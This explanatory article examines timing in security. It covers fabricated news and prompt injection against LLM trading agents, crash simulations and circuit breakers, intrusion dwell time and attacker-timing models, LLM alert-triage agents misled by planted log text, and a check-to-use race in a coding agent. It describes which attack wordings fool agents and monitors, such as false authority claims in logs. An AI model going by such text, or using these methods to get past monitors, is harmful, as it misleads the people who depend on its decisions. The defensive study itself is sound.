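The tariff report began as a distorted account of an interview with Kevin Hassett, an adviser to President Trump. CNBC repeated it on air, and Reuters then published a headline based on CNBC's, so a trader who waited for a second source would have found one. The report was also plausible, since Trump announced a similar pause two days later.

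### False news and injected instructions

In the October study, the reader is a language model. The reference agent consists of about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It receives recent prices for one of 15 US stocks, technical indicators (figures calculated from past prices), its current position and some news. It then decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The attacker can only post text somewhere the agent's news feed covers.

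Over about 10,000 decisions, prompt injection had a 14 percent success rate and fabricated news 62 percent. The rate for news varied with the kind of falsehood:

| Text added to the news | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A false fact, such as an arrest or a resignation | 79% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
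| Claims about the market's mood | 51% |
| Injected instructions | 14% |

Two short false reports changed the decision for all 15 stocks in every run. The agent's policy is to trade on news, so it acts on a false headline by following that policy. Injected instructions conflict with the policy, and the agent usually keeps to the policy. Filters that look for hidden commands do not catch a false headline, because it contains none.

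Stronger models resisted some of these attacks. The five most effective texts succeeded 65 percent of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44 percent against the larger GPT-4o and 45 percent against GPT-5. The larger models can compare a fake indicator panel with the real figures they have received, although GPT-5 often failed to do so. They cannot use their input to check a report that the police have arrested someone.

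In most runs, the researchers placed the false item after the real news and labeled it as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every such item in a smaller test. When the same items appeared first in the feed as ordinary headlines, they changed 46 percent of its decisions. A developer who tested only with labeled items would have concluded that the model was immune.

### What the success rate counts

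Wang and Saxena first record the agent's decision without the false item. They then add the item, run the agent again (ten times in the main tests), and count every run in which the action or the number of shares differs from that baseline. The decision never changed in 150 repeated runs without a false item, so random variation does not explain the differences.

An attacker can profit from any predictable change, so the measure does not require the agent to make a particular trade. But in a separate set of tests based on realistic company and economic events, 87 percent of the changed decisions matched the direction of the false news.

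The measure misses cases in which the agent believes the false item but was already going to make the trade it suggests. Agents that already owned a stock were about to sell it anyway, so the attacks' success rate of zero against them is not evidence that they resisted the false news. Bad news can also change little when the agent owns nothing and plans to buy nothing. This may be why false reports of good earnings succeeded 71 percent of the time and false reports of bad earnings only 22 percent.

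A changed decision may also cost the account's owner little. In a two-month simulation with $10,000 of starting capital, the agent was highly susceptible to false news, but a single false item raised the final value of the account by an average of $30 or $125, depending on the item's direction. In a repeated campaign, however, each item led the agent to place about $16,000 of trades, partly with borrowed money. An attacker able to trade ahead of many such agents might therefore profit even if their owners lost little.

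The 62 percent figure may not hold for larger systems, because the reference agent makes only one model call and no other agent questions its conclusion. In a test on eight stocks, false information succeeded 75 percent of the time against a single agent. The rate fell to 9 percent when three analysts reported to an aggregator, which then advised the trader. It stayed at 74 percent when the analysts debated one another instead, because the debate produced an apparent consensus around the false story.

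*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoRedTrader, an attack that rewrites false financial news in response to the target agent's reactions. Of its false items, 69 percent reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7 percent changed the trade.

### The agent's position and signs of credibility

The fake indicator panel succeeded 91 percent of the time when the agent was about to hold and 12 percent when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena explain that the panel can give an idle agent a reason to trade but cannot easily overturn a purchase that the real indicators support. False facts succeeded 69 percent of the time against agents about to hold and every time against agents about to buy.

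The way the test counts success may explain part of the gap for the panels. The study describes the panels as resembling bullish readings, which suggest that the price will rise. An agent that was about to buy and believed such a panel would still buy, and the test would count this as a failed attack. The comparison also uses different stocks, ten that the agent was about to hold and five that it was about to buy, so other differences between the companies could matter. A better test would give the agent the same stock in both situations and use both bullish and bearish panels.

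The agent also responded to signs of credibility. Removing either the named authority or the urgent wording from a false report of an arrest cut the attack's success rate from 100 percent to zero, although the claim was the same. Describing a report as unconfirmed reduced success by 60 to 80 percent. The drop to zero comes from one story about one stock, with five runs for each wording, so it shows that wording can decide the outcome but not how often it does.

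The agent checked which company a story was about but not whether it was true. False reports written for one company succeeded only 7 percent of the time when shown to an agent trading another. In a test on three stocks, adding 240 ordinary headlines to the feed left the success rate at 100 percent, but those headlines were general market commentary and none contradicted the false report.

A filter that blocked urgent reports from named authorities would also block real breaking news. A false report may have the same text as a true one, so a defender needs other information to tell them apart.

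### One altered day and a month of false news

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) measured lost money instead of changed decisions. Their program trades ten large US stocks once a day, combining a price forecast with the tone of each company's headlines. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, scores the tone. Without an attack, the program earned 19.2 percent in a 14-month simulation beginning in February 2024.

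The attacker could alter headlines about one stock on one day, in ways that people would not notice. One method replaced letters in the company's name with near-identical ones from another alphabet, so the program did not connect the story with the stock. The other added hidden text that made the news seem bad. The researchers tried both methods on each stock for every day with news about it:

| Result over 14 months | Change in return, percentage points |
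|---|---|
| Average with look-alike letters | −3.7 |
| Average with hidden text | −3.2 |
| Worst case: Tesla headlines, February 28, 2024 | −17.7 |
| Best case with look-alike letters: Nvidia headlines, February 29, 2024 | +4.6 |

In the worst case, the program lost nearly all of its profit. The paper's abstract describes this loss as annual, but the loss covers the full 14 months.

One day can matter this much because the program averages the tone of the news over seven days, so a false score affects its trades for a week. Each changed trade also changes the money available for later ones. The effects outlast the deception, as they do when driving software keeps a false track.

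An attacker could not have known that February 28 was the day to choose. With a random choice of stock and day, the program would have lost about 3.7 points on average under the first method, and some choices would have helped it. Rizvani and colleagues compare each attack with an undisturbed run. This comparison does not separate the effect of false news from the program's general sensitivity to small changes. Altering random trades by a similar amount would help.

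In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested a longer deception. During a one-month simulation, they replaced news about selected stocks with a series of invented crises and breakthroughs but left the prices unchanged. They tested an "adaptive" agent, which chose its own tools and actions, and a "procedural" agent, which followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution.

The adaptive agent earned 7.8 percent without the additional news, 11.6 percent with real news and 5.3 percent with false news. The procedural agent earned 5.8 percent with false news, which Yan and colleagues call close to its normal result. In their other experiments, however, they report its normal return as 0.9 or 1.0 percent, so the 5.8 percent return does not show how well it resisted the false news.

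The agents' positions are more informative. When given false news, the adaptive agent at one point had 77 percent of its portfolio in a single stock, while the procedural agent never had more than 19 percent. The procedural agent also kept most of its money in cash. The false stories may have misled it just as easily, but it had less money at risk on each one. The result comes from one month and two agents, so it is weak evidence about fixed procedures in general.

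### Four hundred agents read the same headline

For the September study, Wang and Saxena rated 15 published designs for trading agents. None of the papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model, and none describes both recording where news came from and checking it against a second source. Seven designs have public code, none of which enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. The code cannot place real orders, so anyone who deployed it would have to connect it to a broker and could add limits then.

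The researchers then gave three newer models 300 shares each and an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 percent of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. Each usually sold the whole position. The reference agent needed a named source to act on the arrest story, but these results show that a named source is not necessary for every model and story.

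They also replayed the historical hoaxes. All three models sold on the Emulex release every time. DeepSeek and Gemini sold on the AP tweet in 99 and 96 percent of cases, but Luna almost always held, usually because the report was unconfirmed. Gemini's 96 percent comes from a version that replaced Obama's name with "the President". With the original wording, it sold in only 28 percent of cases, and most of its other replies identified the 2013 hack or described the report as a hoax. A model can appear cautious because it has memorized a famous hoax, so a good test uses a new hoax.

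The researchers simulated one hour of trading in a stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, about as long as TradingAgents, a widely used design, had taken in their measurements. The headline alone lowered the price by 0.1 percent. It caused a crash, defined as a fall of at least 5 percent, in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and 92 percent of runs with 200. With 400 agents, every run crashed, regardless of the model.

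The speed of selling explains most of this. The simulation includes value traders, who buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price falls below $100. If other traders sell *r* shares a second, the price settles where purchases match sales:

fall in price = *r* / 80 dollars.

The table compares this formula with the simulated results.

| Sale | Shares | Time | Fall from the formula | Average simulated fall |
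|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady sale, no agents | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Larger steady sale, no agents | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | About 112,000 | 4 minutes | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The agents sell slightly fewer shares than the first steady seller, but in less than half the time. The rest of their effect probably comes from the way they sell. Each agent sells its whole position in one order, and some orders bunch together by chance. The simulated market also becomes up to five times more sensitive to orders when prices are volatile, so a 300-share sale that normally moves the price by 12 cents can move it by 60.

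Spreading out the orders therefore helps, but less so as the number of agents grows. When each agent had its own decision time of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 percent of runs, and 600 did so in 97 percent. Dividing each sale into four orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

A simulated version of Limit Up-Limit Down never paused trading in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because its reference price fell along with the market. The price still fell 8.2 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents.

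The simulation makes some strong assumptions. Each investor has $30,000 in the same thinly traded stock, and nobody denies the report, which both make a crash more likely. But the value traders always know what the stock is worth and keep buying, whereas real buyers might withdraw. The result shows that ordinary sales can together cause a crash, but 400 is not a reliable threshold for any real stock.

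### Limits outside the model

The researchers tested three controls. The first is a circuit breaker in each agent's trading software. If the price falls unusually fast within a minute, the software freezes new orders for ten minutes without calling the language model. The second is a set of hard limits, which cap an agent's position at 300 shares and stop the agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position. The third lets an agent act on a headline only after a second source confirms it.

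The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. In the last column, other traders make a large sale that lowers the price by 9.2 percent even without agents.

| Control | False headline | Large outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 17.3% |

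The second source works best against the headline but does nothing when agents sell because prices are falling. The order freeze works in both cases because it responds to the price, whatever caused the fall. Hard limits alone still allowed a crash in 6 percent of headline runs, since an agent can sell everything before it has lost 3 percent. With the freeze and hard limits together, no headline run crashed.

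These limits have to halt the agent rather than sell its shares. When the researchers replaced the halt with an automatic sale at a 3 percent loss, 400 of 450 simulated shocks set off the kind of chain reaction that stop orders can cause, and the price fell by more than half.

The freeze also caused false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A higher threshold reduced the number of false alarms and still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of the result without agents.

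### Acting first or waiting for confirmation

Waiting for confirmation protects a trader from false news but gives up some of the profit from true news. Let *p* be the probability that a report is true and *L* the loss from acting on a false one. Let *g* be the gain from acting on a true report at once, and *w* the smaller gain from acting after confirmation. Acting at once is better on average if

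*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / (*g* − *w*).

Suppose a trader would gain 3 percent by acting at once on a true report, gain 1 percent by waiting for confirmation, and lose 4 percent by acting on a false one. The trader should act at once only if the odds that the report is true are better than 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 percent. If a slower trader would gain only 1.5 percent by acting at once, the required probability rises to about 89 percent.

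A trader who waits before acting on a headline can still make some of the profit. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) cites a study by Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found that GPT-4's scores of headlines predicted both the first price reaction and a later drift in the same direction. The effect was stronger for small companies and bad news. However, false news about small companies may also be especially tempting for an attacker, because a given amount of selling moves their share prices further.

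The October study argues that profitable news goes stale within seconds or minutes, which favors small, fast models and leaves little time for checking. This is a good argument for a program that reacts in a second, but a much weaker one for an agent that takes four minutes to decide, which has already missed much of the market's first reaction. A slow agent should also check the news again just before it sends an order, in case someone has denied the report while the model was working (a check-to-use race).

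Acting immediately can lose money even when the news is true, if many others do the same. In one simulation, Wang and Saxena cut the stock's real value by 8 percent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value, and the agents' investors finished 4 to 6 percentage points behind investors who held their shares. The formula above leaves out this effect because it considers one trader at a time.

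Checking a headline against a second source helps only if that source is independent. Reuters and CNBC both carried the tariff report in 2025, but one had relied on the other. In the simulation, when confirmation failed for a random half of 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88 percent of runs. Checking the source's identity is not enough either, since the AP tweet came from AP's real account.

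One compromise is to scale the size of a trade to the amount of evidence. An agent could sell a tenth of its position immediately and the rest after the headline is confirmed. Wang and Saxena proposed a rule like this but did not test it. Such a rule would reduce the damage from each false report, though enough small sales at the same moment could still move a thin market.

### How many accounts could react together

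Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown". Constantin (2026) reports in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* that she was concerned that agents trained in similar ways on similar data would all react to a shock at once, before people could intervene. This could happen even if every agent behaved rationally.

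Shared news feeds make this more likely because they give many agents the same error at the same time. Similar models then tend to interpret it in the same way. The September study cites an experiment in which ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If *n* judgments have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judgments is

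*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

If ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, the correlation between them is about 0.68. At that correlation, even 100 forecasters would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Using different models helps when they disagree, as Luna did with the others about the AP tweet. But all three models usually sold in response to the report of a regulatory investigation, and a population that mixed them crashed the simulated market in 92 percent of runs with 200 agents.

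The broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts in 2026 and, according to Wang and Saxena, reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September. Interactive Brokers and Public.com have introduced similar services. In a simulated market five times as deep as the original, 1,500 agents, equal to about 1 percent of Robinhood's reported accounts, were enough to cause a crash in every run.

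That comparison probably overstates the immediate danger. The 1,500 investors would need to hold $45 million of the same stock between them, and their agents would have to read the same report and sell within a few minutes. A much better estimate of the risk would require knowing how many accounts share a news feed or a model, how much money they hold, and how many need the owner's approval before trading, not just how many accounts there are.

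Regulation covers only part of this problem. Ren and colleagues note that the US guidance on managing the risks of financial models, revised in April 2026, does not cover AI agents. US brokers that connect customers to an exchange must already block orders above preset credit or capital limits, whatever software produced them. Such a limit can stop one very large order, but hundreds of ordinary sales could each pass it. A broker can see the orders from all its customers' agents, so it could also limit how much of one stock they sell in total within a few minutes.

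## Network intrusions and the measurement of dwell time

A false headline has to work within minutes, but someone who breaks into a company's computer network may keep access for months, and the harm can still happen in a few minutes of that time. Security teams often judge intrusions by dwell time, the number of days from first access to detection. This doesn't show when the damage occurred.

### How investigators date a break-in

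The date of detection is usually clear. To find the date of first access, investigators search logs (records of sign-ins, connections and other activity) for the intruder's earliest trace. The date they find depends on which evidence survives, and some intruders erase logs. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), companies typically keep logs for 90 days, but intruders who used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM stayed for 393 days on average. An investigator with only 90 days of logs could date such a break-in about 300 days too late.

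Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, bases its figures on the targeted attacks it investigated. The median dwell time was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. The longer trend is downward. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 146 days for 2015.

These medians exclude undiscovered intrusions, some of which may be the longest of all. Better detection can therefore raise the median for a while, because a company that searches its network thoroughly for the first time may discover an intruder who has been there for years.

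The median can also rise because the mix of cases changes. Suppose investigators handle ten criminal intrusions lasting 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 days, and one espionage case lasting 122 days. The median is 11 days. If the next year brings the same ten criminal cases and three such espionage cases, the median is 13 days, although no intruder has become harder to find. A similar shift probably raised the median in 2025. Espionage groups doubled from 8 to 16 percent of the groups Mandiant observed, and Mandiant attributes the increase in the median largely to espionage and the North Korean workers.

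A single median also hides large differences between victims. Companies that found the intruder themselves took about nine days, while those told by an outsider took 25, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In 44 percent of ransomware cases, where criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attackers. The attackers' message ends the dwell time, so a short dwell time can mean that they finished quickly.

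### Hand-offs in 22 seconds

Some criminal groups specialize in breaking into networks and then pass the access to another group, which steals data or installs ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time from first access to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, but now it often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so the hand-off can be automatic.

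| Measure | Starts | Ends | Cases covered | Median in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | First access | Detection | Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks | 14 days |
| Hand-off time | First group's access | Second group's access | The 9 percent of investigations that involved a hand-off | 22 seconds |

Dwell time can rise while hand-off time falls sharply because the two figures cover different intervals and mostly different cases. Long espionage cases raise the median dwell time but have little to do with hand-offs between criminals. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes a "divergence" between criminals who want immediate impact and spies who want to stay in the network. A single intrusion might also change hands in 22 seconds and remain undetected for two weeks.

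The hand-off time also differs from the time to hazard. After 22 seconds the second group has access but may not have used it. In one 2025 case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's earliest hands-on activity. That group later destroyed backups and installed ransomware. Nobody could have responded in 22 seconds, but a team that isolated the infected computer within an hour would have had a good chance of preventing the damage.

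Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat minor alerts as urgent. This is sensible in cases that involve a hand-off, but most minor alerts are false alarms, and investigating each one leaves analysts less time for the others.

### Long access and brief harm

Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, went undetected for 17 months. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) recounts how it damaged centrifuges by speeding them up in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing unusual. The 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Dwell time clearly distinguishes the two attacks, but it doesn't measure how much damage either one did.

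Counting dwell time in days also obscures the fastest attacks. SANS, a security training organization, cites a three-hour attack in which the intruders touched only one monitored computer. Its dwell time rounds to zero days, the same as if the company had stopped the intruders at the first step.

Suppose an intruder has access for 122 days and does all the damage in ten minutes. Halving the dwell time to 61 days would prevent the damage only if those ten minutes would have fallen in the second half of the original period. The chance of that is 50% if the intruder acts at a random time, and zero if the intruder acts in the first week. A more useful measure would compare the time of the first irreversible action, such as the deletion of a backup, with the time when the defenders regained control.

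Backups matter for the same reason as the bank's recall period in the payments example. In one of Mandiant's cases, attackers wiped millions of backup files from cloud storage. A copy that attackers cannot reach greatly reduces the damage from an attack on the main systems, although it does not shorten dwell time.

### When control itself is the prize

Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, modeled intrusion as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a password or a server. Each has a button that takes control immediately, at a cost. Neither can see the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by pressing the button. Each player tries to maximize

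benefit = fraction of time in control − average cost of moves per unit of time.

For the attacker, a move is a break-in. For the defender, it might be a password reset or a clean reinstallation of a server.

Suppose a break-in costs the attacker as much as two days of control are worth, and the company resets its passwords every *D* days. An attacker who knows the schedule breaks in just after a reset, keeps control for *D* days, and has a net gain worth *D* − 2 days of control. An attacker who does not know the schedule breaks in at a random time, keeps control for *D*/2 days on average, and has an average net gain worth *D*/2 − 2 days.

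| Time between resets | Gain per break-in, schedule known | Gain per break-in, schedule unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5 days | 1.5 days |
| 3 days | 1 day | −0.5 days |
| 1 day | −1 day | −1.5 days |

A rational attacker gives up when the gain is negative, so van Dijk and colleagues advise defenders to make frequent moves that each require few resources. They also found that random timing works better than a fixed schedule against an attacker who can learn when the defender last moved.

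FlipIt suits espionage, where each extra day of access is worth about as much as the last. Van Dijk and colleagues apply it to attackers who want lasting control rather than a one-time mission. A defender who controls a server 99 percent of the time has a nearly perfect score in the game, but the remaining 1 percent is about 14 minutes a day, which may be enough for an attacker to delete the backups.

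### Waiting until the stakes are high

Axelrod and Iliev considered an attacker with a secret capability, such as knowledge of a software flaw that the target has not discovered. Using it may reveal it, so the attacker has to decide whether the current occasion is important enough. In their model the stakes *s* vary from year to year, and the attacker acts whenever they reach a threshold *T*. Four other quantities matter:

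- Stealth, *S*, is the probability that the capability will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, *P*, is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it.
- The discount rate, *w*, is the value today of a gain of 1 next year.
- *G*(*T*) is the average gain when the attacker acts.

The value of the capability, *V*, is then

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*.

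The first term covers years in which the attacker acts, and the second covers years of waiting. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) / [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)].

Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, with *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.4. With a threshold of 3, the attacker acts on a roll of 3, 4, 5 or 6. The probability of acting is 2/3 and the average gain is 4.5, so the numerator is 3. The denominator is 1 − 0.72 + 2/3 × 0.36, or 0.52, and *V* is 5.77. Axelrod and Iliev's results for all six thresholds show that this is the best choice, though only just:

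| Threshold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the capability | 5.47 | 5.75 | 5.77 | 5.43 | 4.58 | 2.94 |

Waiting is more valuable when a few occasions matter far more than the rest. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with the other numbers unchanged, the best threshold is 8, and the attacker acts in half of all years instead of two-thirds. If the capability also never expires while unused but always stops working after one use (*P* = 1, *S* = 0), the best threshold is 32, and the attacker does nothing in five years out of six, on average, until the single use.

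An attacker with a limited budget in a video game faces a similar choice, except that this capability may disappear while its owner waits. Criminals who sell stolen card numbers face roughly constant stakes, so the model predicts that they will act at once and as often as possible. That prediction is consistent with how quickly the criminal groups in Mandiant's data act.

Axelrod and Iliev's case studies are weaker support for the model than the fit suggests. They argue that Stuxnet had low persistence, high stealth and high stakes, and that this explains why its owners used it promptly. But they estimated these qualities after the event, partly from what the attackers did. If the attackers had waited, different estimates could have explained the delay just as well.

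The model implies that a quiet period is weak evidence of safety, because a capable attacker may be waiting for a crisis. Defenders can reduce persistence by finding and fixing flaws sooner. In the die example, if stealth is always half of persistence, cutting persistence from 1 to 0.5 lowers the attacker's best threshold from 4 to 2. The attacker then acts on less important occasions, but the value of the capability falls from 7.69 to 4.52.

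### AI systems that read security alerts

Companies increasingly use language models for triage, or deciding which alerts deserve an analyst's attention. Closed alerts often get no further review. The critical window may therefore be the few seconds in which the model reads the alert, and an intruder who misleads the model in that time may keep access for months.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recording of a four-day attack. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and could search the surrounding logs. Depending on the design, the agents wrongly dismissed between 40.4 and 70.2 percent of the 225 alerts that came from the attack.

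The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. One design dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one search returned records. This is a serious weakness against intruders who make empty searches more likely by deleting logs or staying on unmonitored machines. Asking an agent to review its own decision did not help. One design corrected 16 mistakes this way but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

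Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than passing it to an analyst. This system missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts, took 12.7 seconds per alert and cost about 11 cents. It sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 percent for the five earlier designs.

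The 3.1 percent figure gives every alert equal weight, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, in which an attacker looks for a way in. Only two came from the step in which the attacker gained administrator rights, and the system missed one of them. Two alerts are far too few to establish a rate, but that step probably matters more than hundreds of scans. Weighting each miss by its consequences could give a very different result.

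*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured whole attacks instead of single alerts in a simulated company of 200 people. Language models took about 0.3 to 7.3 seconds per alert, and the fastest were small models running on local hardware. When the language models could close alerts freely, they removed 90 percent of the false alarms they saw, but they also closed every alert for 31 to 44 percent of the attacks.

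In Canale's preferred design, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model may close the rest only when it states high confidence. The detection rules found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts whatever the model decided. Google's Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three newly generated simulations, however, it hid four of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision. The rules were a larger weakness, detecting 88 percent of attacks of the types used to tune them but only 17 percent of other types.

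### Misleading text in the logs

An attacker can often influence what the triage model reads, because logs record parts of the attacker's own requests. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added misleading text to synthetic logs of attacks and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, the small model that also ran the reference trading agent. Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack as harmless. When there was no defense, text that falsely claimed authority made it mislabel 68 percent of the attack logs as harmless.

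Summaries were even easier to distort. Text that imitated the structure of a log affected 96 percent of them, usually by making the model omit or play down the attack. The summaries rarely called the attack harmless outright, so a check for that label would have missed nearly all of these failures.

Averaged over all attacks and tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from 26.6 percent without a defense to 11.8 percent with the strongest one, which restricted the model to a few fixed answers. But false claims of authority still succeeded 33 percent of the time against that defense, compared with 15 percent when the researchers only marked the log fields as untrusted. Restricting the answers limits what the model can write, but misleading text can still influence which answer it chooses.

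These results come from one small model reading one log entry at a time, so they may overstate the risk for newer systems. An intrusion that sets off several alerts is also harder to hide. If five alerts each have an independent 68 percent chance of being dismissed, the chance that all five are dismissed is about 15 percent. In Canale's simulation, an attacker who revised false cover stories after seeing the model's responses got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert in two of seven attacks, but another alert exposed both attacks. Revised cover stories were much more effective against a model without those surrounding rules.

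The risk grows when the AI system can make repairs. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested agents that read performance data and fix faults in computer systems. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) explains that false data could lead these agents to take harmful actions, such as replacing a program with an older, vulnerable version. The false data may last only a moment, but the vulnerable program stays until someone replaces it. Planted text can also take effect after the attacker has gone. A defense that cleaned the data before the agent read it blocked these attacks without harming normal performance, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

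### The time that safeguards take

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos et al., 2026) measures the overhead of screening log text for planted instructions. The full safeguard uses additional model calls to check both the input and the answer. A faster version uses a small model to select which inputs need the full check.

| Safeguard | Planted text detected | Median delay |
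|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 0.31 seconds |
| Small model first | 58.0% | 0.18 seconds |
| Full check | 94.5% | 14.14 seconds |

Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the full check is too slow for a system that must approve each action as it happens. It is fast enough to help an analyst, or an automatic response that can wait about 15 seconds. The 94.5 percent may also be too high, because most of the test texts came from public collections of harmful requests. Such requests look out of place in a log, but a false explanation for suspicious activity can look ordinary.

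The same design limits the damage when the safeguard fails. The model can choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or disabling a user, and separate software checks the details and writes the actual command. This prevents the model from inventing a new kind of command, though it can still choose the wrong user.

### Automatic containment and false alarms

Containment means cutting off an intruder, for example by disabling an account or isolating a computer. In Canale's simulation, a system that acted automatically on the model's decisions contained 17 attacks, in a median of 8.9 minutes. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32, in a median of 28.7 minutes. The automatic system may have handled the easier cases, so the difference in speed is only a rough guide to how much time automation saves. The model itself needs only seconds,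 so a faster one would save little time. Most of the 8.9 minutes probably went on gathering enough evidence to raise an alert.

The automatic system also acted against harmless activity in 2 of its 16 actions a day. As with an unconfirmed headline, acting at once is better on average only if the odds that the alert is genuine exceed *F*/*B*, where *F* is the harm done by a false containment and *B* is the harm avoided by acting before a person can review the alert.

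With 14 correct actions out of 16, the odds that an action is correct are 7 to 1, so *B* needs to be only one-seventh of *F*. But the simulated company faced dozens of attacks a day. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity caused as many false alarms as before, there would be 0.14 correct actions and 2 false ones a day. Only about 7 percent of actions would then be correct, and *B* would have to be about 14 times *F*.

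One false alarm can also affect many people at once. On the weekend of April 19, 2025, Microsoft's Entra ID, a service that manages sign-ins for companies, locked out legitimate users because a new feature wrongly flagged their passwords as leaked. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* quotes Microsoft saying it had "inadvertently" generated the alerts. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that numerous organizations were affected and that Microsoft blamed internal logging errors. Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes an administrator discovering on a Saturday morning that their own account was blocked. An attacker who could cause such a lockout deliberately might lock out the people best placed to respond.

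Containment is safer when it is narrow and easy to undo. Isolating one laptop for ten minutes gives an analyst time to investigate, much as the five-second pause gave buyers time to return during the Flash Crash. Deleting a file or shutting down a factory controller may do lasting harm. Koutidis and colleagues also cap the number of actions in each cycle and impose a delay before the system can repeat an action on the same target. The cap could have confined the Entra error to a few accounts until someone checked. But it would also slow the response when ransomware really is spreading to hundreds of computers.

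## Language-model agents that use tools

Agents with a wider set of tools can send emails, edit files and buy things, whereas AI systems that triage security alerts mainly sort what they read. An agent with these tools often takes several seconds to choose an action, and the facts behind its choice can change before it acts. An attacker can exploit this delay, the order in which true information reaches the agent, or the step at which the agent first reads a planted instruction.

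### A file that changes after the agent checks it

Suppose an agent has to run a script from a shared folder.

1. The agent opens the script and correctly judges it harmless.
2. While the model is working out the next step, someone replaces the script with a different one of the same name.
3. The agent runs the script by name and so runs the new one.

The agent treated the name as if it still referred to the same file. Programmers have dealt with such check-to-use races for decades. The usual remedy is to keep hold of the checked object itself instead of relying on its name. Here, the agent could copy the script to a private folder, then inspect and run the copy.

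Similar race conditions have affected real products. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The program asks users whether they trust an unfamiliar project when they open it, but versions before 1.0.111 could run the project's code before the user answered. A second flaw could leak the user's access keys before they answered. Later versions fix both flaws.

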